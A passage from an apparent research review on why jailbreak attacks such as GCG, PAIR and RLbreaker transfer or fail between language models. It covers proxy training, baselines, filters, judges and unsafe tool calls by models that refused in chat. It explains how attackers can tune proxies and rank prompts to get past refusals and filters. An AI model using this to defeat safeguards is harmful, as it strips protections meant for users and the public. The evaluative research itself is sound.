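The distinction between harmfulness and refusal suggests a way to refine the theory of shared representations. If a jailbreak works by hiding the harm in a request, its transfer may depend mainly on whether the two models represent the text similarly. If the model represents the request as harmful but still complies, transfer may depend more on how each developer trained its model to refuse. Comparing how well the two kinds of attack transfer between similar models with different safety training would test this.

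### When a prompt fits its source too closely

A prompt can also fail to transfer because the search has adapted it to peculiarities of the source model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main obstacle.

One study measured how much each part of a prompt influenced a model's judgement of the user's intent by removing that part and recording how the prediction changed. In one example, a GCG suffix developed on Llama-2-7B accounted for 63% of the influence on that model but only 35% on Llama-2-13B. The share for the text that PAIR added to the same request fell from 67% to 43%. Because the added text had less influence on the larger model, the harmful words could have more, and the model could refuse. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix can draw attention away from the request, and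 suggests that the effect may weaken on another model.

Lin and colleagues then swapped the two halves of the added text. Its influence on the source model fell from 63% to 40% for GCG and from 67% to 49% for PAIR. They take this to mean that the attacks depend on a precise sequence fitted to the source model. But swapping the halves of an ordinary paragraph could also make it less effective, so the test is weak evidence of overfitting.

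Their transfer results are more informative. Both attacks used Llama-2-7B as the source, and a reply counted as a success if it contained no listed refusal phrase:

| Target | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

PAIR transferred more evenly than GCG. Lin and colleagues attribute this to PAIR's readable prompts, which depend less on how one model responds to a particular string of tokens. However, replies to PAIR's prompts averaged only 1.5 to 2.4 out of 5 on a separate harmfulness measure, so many of the replies counted as successes probably contained little harmful content.

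Fitting to the source model can't by itself explain the GCG column. The suffixes were equally fitted to Llama-2-7B for every target, yet they almost always failed on a larger Llama-2 model and nearly always succeeded on a model from another developer, so how readily the target refuses must also matter. Some of the apparent successes may not have needed the suffix, since Vicuna answered 24% of plain requests in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

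The theories of overfitting and shared representations can both be true. Angell and colleagues' main comparison used a fixed set of prompts, so no search had adapted them to the source model. GCG does use a search to adapt its suffixes to the source model. A longer search might make a suffix stronger on that model but less likely to work on others, which would make strength a poorer predictor of transfer.

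Neither theory easily explains why attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which refuses less firmly, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain that difference.

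## When the two models refuse differently

Attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other because one model's refusals are easier to overturn. Two models may also forbid different topics, word their refusals differently, or differ in whether they have a filter. Each difference affects both the attack and the figures researchers use to measure transfer.

### How starting points distort success rates

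Suppose an attacker develops a prompt on a lenient source model and then tries it on a strict target, with the same 100 forbidden requests for both. The numbers are invented:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests answered | 80 | 5 |
| Requests answered under attack | 90 | 12 |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 12% |
| ASR gain | 10 points | 7 points |

The drop in raw success rate, from 90% on the source to 12% on the target, overstates how badly the attack transfers, because raw rates also count the prompts each model answers without an attack. Of the source's 90 answers, 80 needed no attack. The gain, which leaves out such answers for both models, falls only from 10 points to 7.

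The gain also depends on the starting point, in a different way. The source refused only 20 plain requests, so an attack could gain at most 20 points on it, compared with 95 on the target. If the models still answered every request under attack that they had answered when asked plainly, the attack overturned half of the source's refusals but only about 7% of the target's. By this measure the attack transferred badly after all. The gain shows how many extra answers an attacker gets, and the share of overturned refusals shows how well the attack defeats refusal. Calculating either one requires the plain-request rate, which several transfer studies leave out.

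Chance can also produce a small gain. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. In the invented example, if the two runs on the target were independent samples, the interval for the target's 7-point gain would run from about −1 to 15 points, so the attack might have had no effect.

### Different forbidden topics

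If the source model answers questions on a topic, an attacker can't use it to test whether a prompt gets past refusals on that topic. The opposite mismatch makes an attack seem to transfer better than it does. If the source refuses questions about home brewing and the target answers them, every brewing prompt will seem to transfer, even though the target would have answered the plain question.

An average refusal rate can hide such differences. Meade and colleagues sent plain requests from five collections to each of their models and used Llama-Guard to count harmful answers. Two of the models had almost the same average but very different weak spots:

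| Model | Theft, fraud, hacking and similar | Controversial subjects | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 35.0% | 2.5% | 12.0% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 23.1% | 11.8% |

The collection on controversial subjects has only 40 requests, so the gap there is about eight answers. Even so, an attack developed on one of these models and tested on the other could appear to transfer well or badly depending on which collection the researcher used.

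In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed GCG prompts on Llama 3 with 20 requests from HarmBench, then tested them on two larger sets of requests. On HarmBench, the prompts succeeded on 2.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.8% of requests to GPT-4. On AIR-Bench, a collection based on government regulations and company policies, they succeeded on 24.9% and 28.1%. Success on Llama 3 changed much less, from 31.5% to 37.9%. Llama 2 and GPT-4 probably answer more requests from AIR-Bench than from HarmBench without any attack, but the study doesn't report those rates.

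Beyer and colleagues argue that no definition of harm fits every developer, and recommend testing jailbreaks only with requests that most developers forbid. They point out that AdvBench, the collection used in the GCG and RLbreaker experiments, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Some collections also contain mistakes. One of the five that Meade and colleagues used as unsafe instructions includes a question about which country the Dutch live in, which no correct answer could make harmful. The suffixes they tested gained least on that collection, possibly in part because of entries like this one.

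### Different firmness

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request when asked plainly and still be easy to jailbreak. Meade and colleagues showed this with GCG suffixes on 13 open models. They used three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used successfully: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each set, they tuned three suffixes on 25 harmful requests, then tested them on the other models with the same requests.

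The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β. These models had answered none of the plain requests, so a zero gain means that no suffix drew a harmful answer from them. The result is stronger because the test reused the requests on which the suffixes were tuned, which should have made success easier. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some success on MPT-7B, and suffixes tuned only on Vicuna had some on Guanaco-7B.

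Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 that Zou and colleagues reported, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They object to the claim that the suffixes work universally.

The three resistant models had all received preference optimisation for safety. Six of the 13 models had this training, two each from the Llama2, Gemma and Starling families. Meade and colleagues used these six as sources, singly and in pairs from the same family. None of the nine source sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Transfer was unreliable even between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, which come from the same developer.

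That last result is weaker evidence in the direction from Llama2-13B to Llama2-7B. The suffixes tuned on Llama2-13B gained only 4 percentage points on that model, or one request in 25. Two of the three had drawn no harmful answer from it by the end of the 24-hour search, so there was almost no effect to transfer. The suffixes tuned on Llama2-7B worked better on their own source model, with an average success rate of 50% by a keyword check in a separate run. Their failure on Llama2-13B is therefore better evidence that the two models differ, and it agrees with the 1.4% that Lin and colleagues measured for the same pair.

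#### Does copying refusals copy their strength?

The other approach to safety is supervised fine-tuning alone. Meade and colleagues used it to imitate the chat version of Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned the base version, which has no chat training, on the chat version's replies to ordinary users' prompts.

The imitation, called DistilLlama2-7B, copied Llama2-7B's refusals almost perfectly. It gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of plain requests across the five collections, compared with none for Llama2-7B and 1.0% for Starling-7B-β. But it was less robust than Llama2-7B. When the researchers ran GCG directly on the imitation, the gain was high within the first few steps of the search, while attacks on Llama2-7B took longer and succeeded less often.

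Two other fine-tuned models showed the same weakness. Suffixes from other models transferred well to Koala-7B, another imitation model, and to Saferpaca-7B, which was trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples and answered only 2.1% of plain requests harmfully. The suffixes hardly transferred at all to Llama2-7B or Starling-7B-β, even when the researchers picked the best of 21 source sets for each target.

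A likely reason is that the proxy learned to imitate the target mostly from ordinary prompts, which show what the target refuses but not how it handles a request followed by a string of odd tokens. A proxy can therefore match the target on every plain request and still be far easier to jailbreak. When it is, success on the proxy is poor evidence that an attack will work on the target.

Differences in system messages complicate the comparison between training methods. OpenChat-3.5 also resisted the transferred suffixes, although it had no preference optimisation for safety. The researchers gave it the same system message as Llama2 and Starling, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT had messages that asked only for helpful or polite answers. The message may explain some of OpenChat's resistance, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the Gemma models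 resisted without any system message and the suffixes worked on DistilLlama2-7B even though its training included the Llama2 message.

#### From a firm model to a lenient one

Chen and colleagues tested both directions with RLbreaker. They trained its policy on one model, then used the policy and the prompt structures it had produced to attack another. The table gives the share of test questions on which GPT-4 accepted the reply:

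| Source and target | RLbreaker | AutoDAN | GPTFUZZER | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b to Vicuna-7b | 75% | 19% | 34% | 68% |
| Vicuna-7b to Llama2-7b | 20% | 23% | 23% | 1% |
| Llama2-7b to Mixtral | 29% | 9% | 19% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7b to Mixtral | 55% | 18% | 30% | 3% |

RLbreaker succeeded on 75% of questions when transferred from Llama2-7b to Vicuna, and on 20% in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy must learn more sophisticated strategies against a firmly aligned source model, and that these then work easily on a weaker model. GPTFUZZER and PAIR show the same asymmetry. Chen and colleagues write that AutoDAN does too, but their table lists 19% from Llama2-7b to Vicuna and 23% in the opposite direction.

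These are raw rates, so some of the 75% may come from questions Vicuna would have answered anyway. Vicuna answered 8% of plain AdvBench requests in Meade and colleagues' tests and 24% of plain requests in Nguyen and colleagues', while Llama 2 answered none in either study. Subtracting the 24% still leaves a gain of about 51 points on Vicuna, compared with 20 on Llama2-7b, so the difference in baseline rates is too small to explain the asymmetry.

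Against Mixtral, Vicuna was a better source than Llama2-7b for three of the four attacks, including RLbreaker. This result fits Chen and colleagues' explanation less well, because if firmer sources produced better attacks, Llama2-7b should have been the better source here too. The target's firmness seems to matter more than the source's, and attacks may transfer better between some pairs of models than others.

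RLbreaker's transfer test is also more lenient than the one for GCG suffixes. The policy keeps rewriting prompts for the new target, and GPT-4's output determines when it stops. A GCG suffix stays fixed, so it cannot adapt to a target that refuses differently.

#### Newer models

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attacks on more recent models. To test transfer, they developed prompts on DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and tried them on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The average success rate on the targets ranged from 3.7% for CipherChat, which encodes the request, to 43.4% for LLM-Adaptive, which pushes the model to begin with an agreeable word.

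Xu and colleagues also calculated a transfer ratio, an attack's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the source model. Three attacks had an average ratio above 1, which would mean that they worked better on the targets than on the models they were developed against. The researchers suggest that prompts made against a well-defended source may fail there but succeed on a weaker target.

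That can happen, but the averages exaggerate it. DrAttack, which relies on a hand-designed strategy, succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude in the main experiment. If the prompts made on Claude then succeeded on 11.4% of requests to the targets, DrAttack's overall transfer average, the ratio for that one source would be 4.6. A single source with a very low success rate can therefore pull the average far above 1. Dividing the average success on the targets by the average success on the four sources avoids this problem:

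| Attack | Average success on targets | Published average ratio | Ratio of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip (reorders the text) | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |

The last column is approximate because it uses source rates from the main experiment. All three attacks still have values below 1, so they were less effective overall on new models. Prompts from a firm source model can do better on a lenient target, but they usually did not.

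How firmly a model refuses also depends on the attack. In the main experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar average attack success rates, at 23.2% and 23.6%. But GPTFUZZER succeeded on 1% of requests to Claude and 64% of requests to Gemini, while ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded on 79.5% for Claude and 27% for Gemini. An attacker would therefore learn little from the averages about whether one model is a good proxy for the other.

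A later release date doesn't guarantee that a model resists jailbreaks better, either. Xu and colleagues describe a large improvement in the latest models, and LLM-Adaptive's success rate fell from over 90% on several older models to 5% or less on Claude, Gemini, o1-mini and Qwen2.5-Max. But the attack still succeeded on 95% of requests to Qwen3-235B, which came out in 2025. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest target in the transfer test had 27 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence of how attacks would transfer to the strongest models of late 2026.

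### Different wording

Only some models naturally begin their replies with the agreeable phrase that GCG targets. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model that usually agrees in different words is harder to push toward that phrase. Such a model seems more robust than it is, because part of its resistance comes from how it words its agreement.

Yang and colleagues found several signs that models differ in how they tend to open and lay out their replies. They had to use different openings for Llama 2 and Llama 3 because the search worked poorly on Llama 3 with the usual one. Even after GCG had jailbroken Llama 3, the required opening was less probable than the model's own replies to harmless requests. Its loss, which is lower for more probable text, stayed above the range of 0.04 to 0.24 that the researchers measured for those replies. When guided toward numbered steps, Llama 3 and Gemma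 tended toward bold headings and Llama 2 toward plain text. These tendencies have nothing to do with safety, but an attack that requires one model's layout will work less well on a model that tends toward another.

The researchers therefore relaxed the objective in two ways. They removed the mismatch between the required opening and the way the model would actually begin, and they scored only the first few tokens instead of the whole opening. The table gives success rates for prompts developed on Llama 3, averaged over three runs:

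| Model | Original objective | Relaxed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (the source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4% | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement came from lenient targets. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma became easier to jailbreak but still refused most requests. Wording was therefore part of the barrier between these models, but the targets' firmness remained after the researchers had reduced that part.

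The rise in transfer success from 18.4% to 50.3% also reflects a stronger attack in general. The relaxed objective raised success on the source model in nearly the same proportion, so transfer stayed at about 0.6 of the source rate. With Llama 2 as the source, that ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.64, so in that case the relaxed objective did make prompts transfer better.

Removing the mismatch in the opening helped more than relaxing the number of scored tokens. The first change raised average transfer from Llama 3 to 44.8%, while the second alone left it at 14.1%. The second change helped mainly with firm targets once the first was in place. It raised success on Llama 2 from 4.7% to 21.0%, although results varied widely between runs, and made no difference on Qwen2.

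To remove the mismatch, Yang and colleagues had the prompt tell the model how to begin its reply. This instruction may itself explain some of the gains, since Wei and colleagues had already found that such an instruction can work as a jailbreak. None of the four conditions in the main comparison used the instruction without an optimised prompt, so how much it contributed is unknown.

#### Aiming away from a refusal

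An attack can also try to make refusal phrases less likely. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) add this aim to GCG's usual one. They argue that refusals are an easier target for the search because they are more predictable than harmful answers, which can take many forms.

The argument is reasonable for a model that refuses in stock phrases, but weaker if the target model refuses in other ways. A search that suppresses "I cannot" on the source model has no direct effect on a target that declines by offering general advice, because that reply contains none of the listed phrases.

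Zhou and colleagues also show that an agreeable opening is an imperfect goal even on the source model. When they compared the loss and success rate of suffixes sampled throughout a GCG run, the suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful. They attribute this to averaging the loss over all the tokens of the opening, since a suffix can score well on the later tokens while the first token still leads to a refusal. An attacker who sends only the lowest-loss suffix to the target may therefore miss a better one.

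#### When wording misleads the judge

Two models can also appear to differ only because their wording affects the measurement. Zhou and colleagues give examples of replies that open by agreeing and then refuse. A keyword check that reads only the first 32 tokens may count such a reply as a successful attack. A check that reads 512 tokens can make the opposite mistake, counting a harmful answer as a refusal because it ends with a warning about the law.

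Two models that refuse differently will trigger these errors at different rates. Language-model judges have a similar problem. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with the StrongREJECT judge on 5.27 million replies. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by up to 24% across models, even though all four models were derived from the same version of Mistral. A transfer study could therefore find a difference between source and target that would shrink or disappear with another judge.

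They recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. In a transfer test, the sample should include replies from both models, since a judge that is accurate on the source model's replies may be inaccurate on the target's.

### A filter on one side only

When only the target has a filter, the attack has to get past a defense that it wasn't developed against. Suppose a prompt gets the target to comply with 60 of 100 requests and a filter blocks 50 of those replies. The attacker sees a success rate of 10% and may conclude that the model refuses firmly, even though it complied with most of the requests. Developing the prompt further on an unfiltered proxy would not help, because the main obstacle is the filter rather than the model's refusals.

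If only the source has a filter, the attacker may make the opposite mistake and discard prompts that would have worked on the target.

Xu and colleagues measured how much a filter changes the result. They added Llama-Guard to two open models and calculated the share of each attack's successes that it prevented:

| Attack | Prevented on Mistral-7B | Prevented on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 99% | 100% |
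| Best-of-N | 98% | 100% |
| CipherChat | 90% | 22% |
| ReNeLLM | 59% | 27% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 0% |
| PAIR | 25% | 0% |

A filter can therefore reverse the ranking of attacks. LLM-Adaptive had the highest average in the transfer test, at 43.4%, compared with 28.4% for PAIR. If the targets had used this filter and it had prevented the same share of each attack as on Llama-3-8B, LLM-Adaptive would have fallen to zero and PAIR would have stayed at 28.4%. The filter may detect fewer of PAIR's prompts because they are ordinary prose written by a language model.

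The filter's effect also depended on the model behind it. It prevented 90% of CipherChat's successes on Mistral but only 22% on Llama-3-8B. Without the filter, the attack had already succeeded far less often on Llama-3-8B, and the filter apparently tended to miss the prompts that did succeed there. Multiplying a model's unfiltered success rate by the filter's average pass rate would therefore give the wrong estimate of the attack's success rate with the filter in place.

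Many transfer figures come from tests without filters. Chen and colleagues left filters out of the RLbreaker experiments, following earlier attack papers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that flags improbable text can still detect their improved prompts, so a target with such a filter might block many attacks that succeeded in their tests.

Other settings can change the result even when the model's weights stay the same. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable set-ups. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat format, the filtering of candidate tokens and the numerical precision of the weights, and it was 47% without a system message. An attacker who develops an attack on a downloaded copy of a model may therefore get different results on the hosted version, and a gap of ten percentage points between a source and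 a target does not necessarily reflect a difference in safety training.

### Refusing in chat but acting with tools

The same model can also refuse differently when it has tools, such as functions that send money or change a record. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote three versions of each harmful request: one for ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools in which the wording added pressure or resembled a jailbreak. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it left out a required approval.

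| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and pressure | Unsafe call with tools after refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 68% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 45% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

The second and third percentage columns cover all harmful requests, and the last covers only those the model refused in chat. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe calls. A proxy chosen because its chat refusals match the target's could therefore be a poor match once both models have tools.

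A model may have a low rate of unsafe calls because it rarely uses tools, rather than because it is careful. Command R had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

The comparison between chat and tools cannot separate the effect of the setting from the effect of wording, because the versions for models with tools also named specific tools. The researchers also recorded the tool calls without carrying them out, so the study does not show how much harm each would have done.

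Part of the change is visible inside the models. In four of the five, activity along the refusal direction was lower with tools than in chat, and in all five, lower activity made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring this activity to its chat level prevented between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. Mostly it did so by stopping the model from calling any tool, and the remaining calls were seldom safer.

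Gupta and colleagues did not test transfer between models, but their results affect how a transfer test should measure the starting point of a tool-using target. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls for 54% of requests without added pressure and 68% with it, a gain of about 13 points. The gain was 9 points on Mistral, 3 on Command R and zero on Llama, while Gemma became slightly safer. Qwen refused three quarters of the requests in chat, so a researcher who used its chat replies as the starting point would attribute to the attack many unsafe calls that the model makes without one.

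## How far adapting the proxy to the target closes the gap

If differences between two models keep an attack from transferring, training the proxy on the target's behaviour might help. Four studies have tried this, but they differ in what they teach the proxy. *LoFT* (Shah, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained it on the target's answers to questions close to the harmful ones. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2024) used answers to harmless questions. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used the proxy to suggest changes to a prompt and the target's responses to choose between them. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model only to predict which of two prompts is more likely to work.

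| Study | What the proxy learns from | What it is meant to match | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Answers to near-harmful questions | The target's behaviour near those questions | 39 points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4, 0.5 on Claude |
| Mu and colleagues | Answers to harmless questions | The target's general behaviour | 92 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2 on GPT-4o mini |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Responses to prompts tried during the search | The target's reaction to similar prompts | −6 points on Llama 2, +6 and +4 on two versions of GPT-3.5 |
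| Zhang and colleagues | How often each of many prompts succeeded | The order of the prompts, from worst to best | 7 to 18 points from using the top-ranked prompts |

The success rates are out of date, since nearly all the targets date from 2023 and 2024. The comparisons within each study are still useful because they show which part of the design produced the gain.

### Training on answers near the harmful questions

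GCG searches among prompts that all contain the harmful request, so Shah and colleagues reasoned that a proxy needs to resemble the target only in that neighbourhood. They collected answers to variations on 25 harmful requests, trained two Vicuna models on them and ran GCG on the result. People then judged whether the target's replies were relevant and harmful:

| Source of the proxy's training answers | Success on ChatGPT | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude |
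|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 14.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 43.6% | 8.7% | 0% |

The reported gains of 39, 7 and 0.5 points compare the first row with the best figure in each column, and none comes from a proxy trained on the target's own answers. Training the proxy on those answers gained about 10 points on ChatGPT, lost 0.3 on GPT-4 and gained nothing on Claude.

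This result fits poorly with the theory behind the method. If resemblance to the target were what mattered, Claude's answers should have helped most against Claude. Shah and colleagues suggest that Claude's variations helped because they stayed closer to the wording of the harmful requests. The training may also have changed how readily the proxies complied, but the study reports no success rates for the proxies.

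The drop from 39 points to 7 is largely because GPT-4 started with a much lower success rate than ChatGPT. Claude's answers multiplied the success rate by about nine on ChatGPT and about seven on GPT-4. ChatGPT was also easier to match because Vicuna had already been trained on replies from an earlier version of it.

Suffixes from the untrained proxies never got past Claude's refusals, so the attacker had almost nothing to improve on. Adapting the proxies raised the success rate by 0.5 points, but this gain may not be real. The published percentages fit a test set of about 390 requests, so the gain would amount to two replies. Human judges counted those replies as answers, while the keyword check counted every reply to the adapted proxies' suffixes as a refusal.

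The 39-point gain also depends on a weak baseline, GCG run on two untrained proxies. With four untrained proxies, GCG succeeded on 20.8% of requests to ChatGPT, and the best trained proxies beat that by 23 points.

A keyword check alone would have greatly overstated the attack's success on GPT-4. Training the proxy on GPT-4's answers raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 36.9% to 89.7%, which looks like the largest gain in the study, but people judged only about 1% of the replies to be successes. Most of the replies were about football, a word that appeared in the suffix.

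### Training on harmless answers

Mu and colleagues tested whether ordinary questions, such as a request for an apple pie recipe, were enough to adapt the proxy to the target. They trained the proxy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the target's answers to up to 20,000 general instructions, of which a safeguard model flagged 0.4% as harmful. They developed jailbreak prompts on the trained proxy and sent them to the target. A request counted as a success if at least one of three prompts produced a reply that the safeguard model classified as harmful.

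Adapting the proxy to GPT-3.5 Turbo raised GCG's success rate against that model from 0 to 92% on 50 AdvBench requests. Adapting it to GPT-4o mini, using that model's answers, raised GCG's success rate against GPT-4o mini only from 0 to 2%, or one request. AutoDAN did better against GPT-4o mini on the same requests, rising from 30% to 50%, but it reached only 5% on a set of more specific requests from StrongREJECT. Making a proxy resemble the target may help an attacker find weaknesses, but only those the target already has.

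Results for other proxies raise doubts about the 92% as well:

| Proxy | Training answers | GCG success on the proxy | GCG success on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | The instruction dataset's own answers | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0% |
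| Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0% |
| GPT2-XL | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 0% |

Before training, GCG failed on Llama 3 8B Instruct itself, so there was no working attack to transfer. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, which is why Angell and colleagues mixed the student's own refusals into their distillation data. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the proxy easier to attack rather than more like the target. The second row supports this if, as its label seems to indicate, the training answers did not come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, since training on them still reached 50%.

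GCG attacks built on four of the five kinds of proxy did not transfer to the target at all, although all five had been adapted to it and GCG worked on each of them. The failure with Vicuna is surprising because Vicuna had already been trained on ChatGPT's replies.

The training method mattered too. When Mu and colleagues used preference optimisation with the target's answer as the preferred one, training on 1,000 instructions gave 66% and training on 20,000 gave 0%. Supervised fine-tuning had given 46% and 92%, respectively.

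These swings are less surprising given that each percentage rests on only three suffixes. Each GCG run produced a single suffix for all the requests, so one unusually good suffix could account for most of a high score. The researchers had also tuned the suffixes on 25 of the 50 test requests. They acknowledge having no theory of why harmless answers help.

### Do copied answers carry the refusal boundary?

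Both methods assume that a proxy that answers like the target will also fail like it. Suppose a cooking assistant refuses questions about sourdough but answers all others. A proxy trained on its answers about pizza and flatbread will write similar recipes, but those answers don't show which questions the assistant refuses. Adding its refusals to the training data may not be enough, because the proxy might learn to refuse any question containing the word "starter", including one about soup as a starter, and still answer a question about wild yeast that the assistant would refuse.

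Shah and colleagues discarded this information by removing every refusal from the training data, which left only 18% of Claude's replies to the near-harmful questions and 59% of GPT-4's. Keeping the refusals might not have solved the problem, since Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama 2 copied its refusals almost perfectly and was still much easier to jailbreak than the original.

Research on distillation for other purposes also finds that a student can learn from a teacher without learning where it draws the line:

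- *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to make them resist jailbreaks in several languages, but they became less safe. The paper names nuanced "boundary" examples as a main cause. Removing these reduced the damage, and two models ended up with lower jailbreak rates.
- *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned to be safer without refusing too much. The method was meant to achieve this, so the result shows only that a student can leave the teacher's boundary behind.
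- *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) planted a habit of refusing any request that contained a trigger word. Students trained on the teacher's written answers picked it up only weakly.

Harmless answers can carry some information about refusals, though. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals by suppressing activity along the refusal direction. They then trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts and measured how much of the damage passed on:

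transfer ratio = rise in the student's attack success rate / rise in the teacher's attack success rate

The baseline for the student's rise is a control student that learned from the unaltered teacher. With the strongest suppression, the Llama 2 teacher's success rate rose from 1% to 97%. Its student's rate was 33%, compared with 2% for the control, so the student's rise was 0.32 times the teacher's (31/96). For Qwen2.5, the ratio was 0.61. Milder changes sometimes barely passed to the student. When the Llama 2 teacher's rate was 45%, its student's was only 5%.

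These students came from the same model families as their teachers, and König and colleagues warn that the effect may fail between different base models. An attacker who trains an open proxy on a closed target's answers will usually be working with two different base models. The study also had no control with a teacher disturbed in a random direction, so some of the damage may come from training on slightly abnormal answers.

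An attacker has an easier task when the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies this case by using several fine-tuned proxies to guide an attack on a fine-tuned Llama 2. Adding proxies improved transfer moderately, but going from two to three helped little.

### Predicting only which prompt works better

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model as their proxy to predict which of two prompts for the same harmful question would succeed more often against the target. They turned each of 80 questions into 75 prompts, each presenting the question as an outline with a different arrangement, and sent every prompt to the target 20 times. Many prompts worked on some tries and failed on others, so their success rates gave the proxy information about the target's refusal boundary.

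The researchers used two measures. Average long response (ALR) is the share of a prompt's replies that exceed 300 characters, on the assumption that shorter ones are refusals. Attack success rate is the share that GPT-5-nano marked as unsafe in at least one of three readings. The table shows how often the proxy chose correctly on 20 questions it had not trained on:

| Target | Average long response | Attack success rate |
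|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 | 90.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen | 79.2% | 73.5% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the proxy closed 82% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy when predicting whether the target would write a long response, but only 38% when predicting whether the attack would succeed in getting a harmful reply. Predicting length would be little help in predicting refusal for a model that declines with a long explanation and safer suggestions.

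The researchers dropped pairs whose rates differed by less than 0.2, which raised the accuracy by removing the hardest choices. But a difference of 0.2 is only four replies out of 20, which can easily arise by chance, so even a perfect predictor would have got some pairs wrong.

Some of what the proxy learned was specific to the questions it had seen. On GPT-4o mini, it ranked new prompts correctly 83.1% of the time for familiar questions, compared with 69.2% for unfamiliar ones. Predicting each prompt's success rate directly, instead of comparing two prompts, was only about 60% accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large differences in success rate between topics, which a comparison within one question avoids.

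An attacker gained less than the proxy's accuracy might suggest. Using only the 20% of prompts that the proxy ranked highest raised the average success rate from 42.5% to 49.7% in the weakest case and from 40.3% to 57.8% in the strongest. Collecting the data took 120,000 replies from each target, all to harmful questions.

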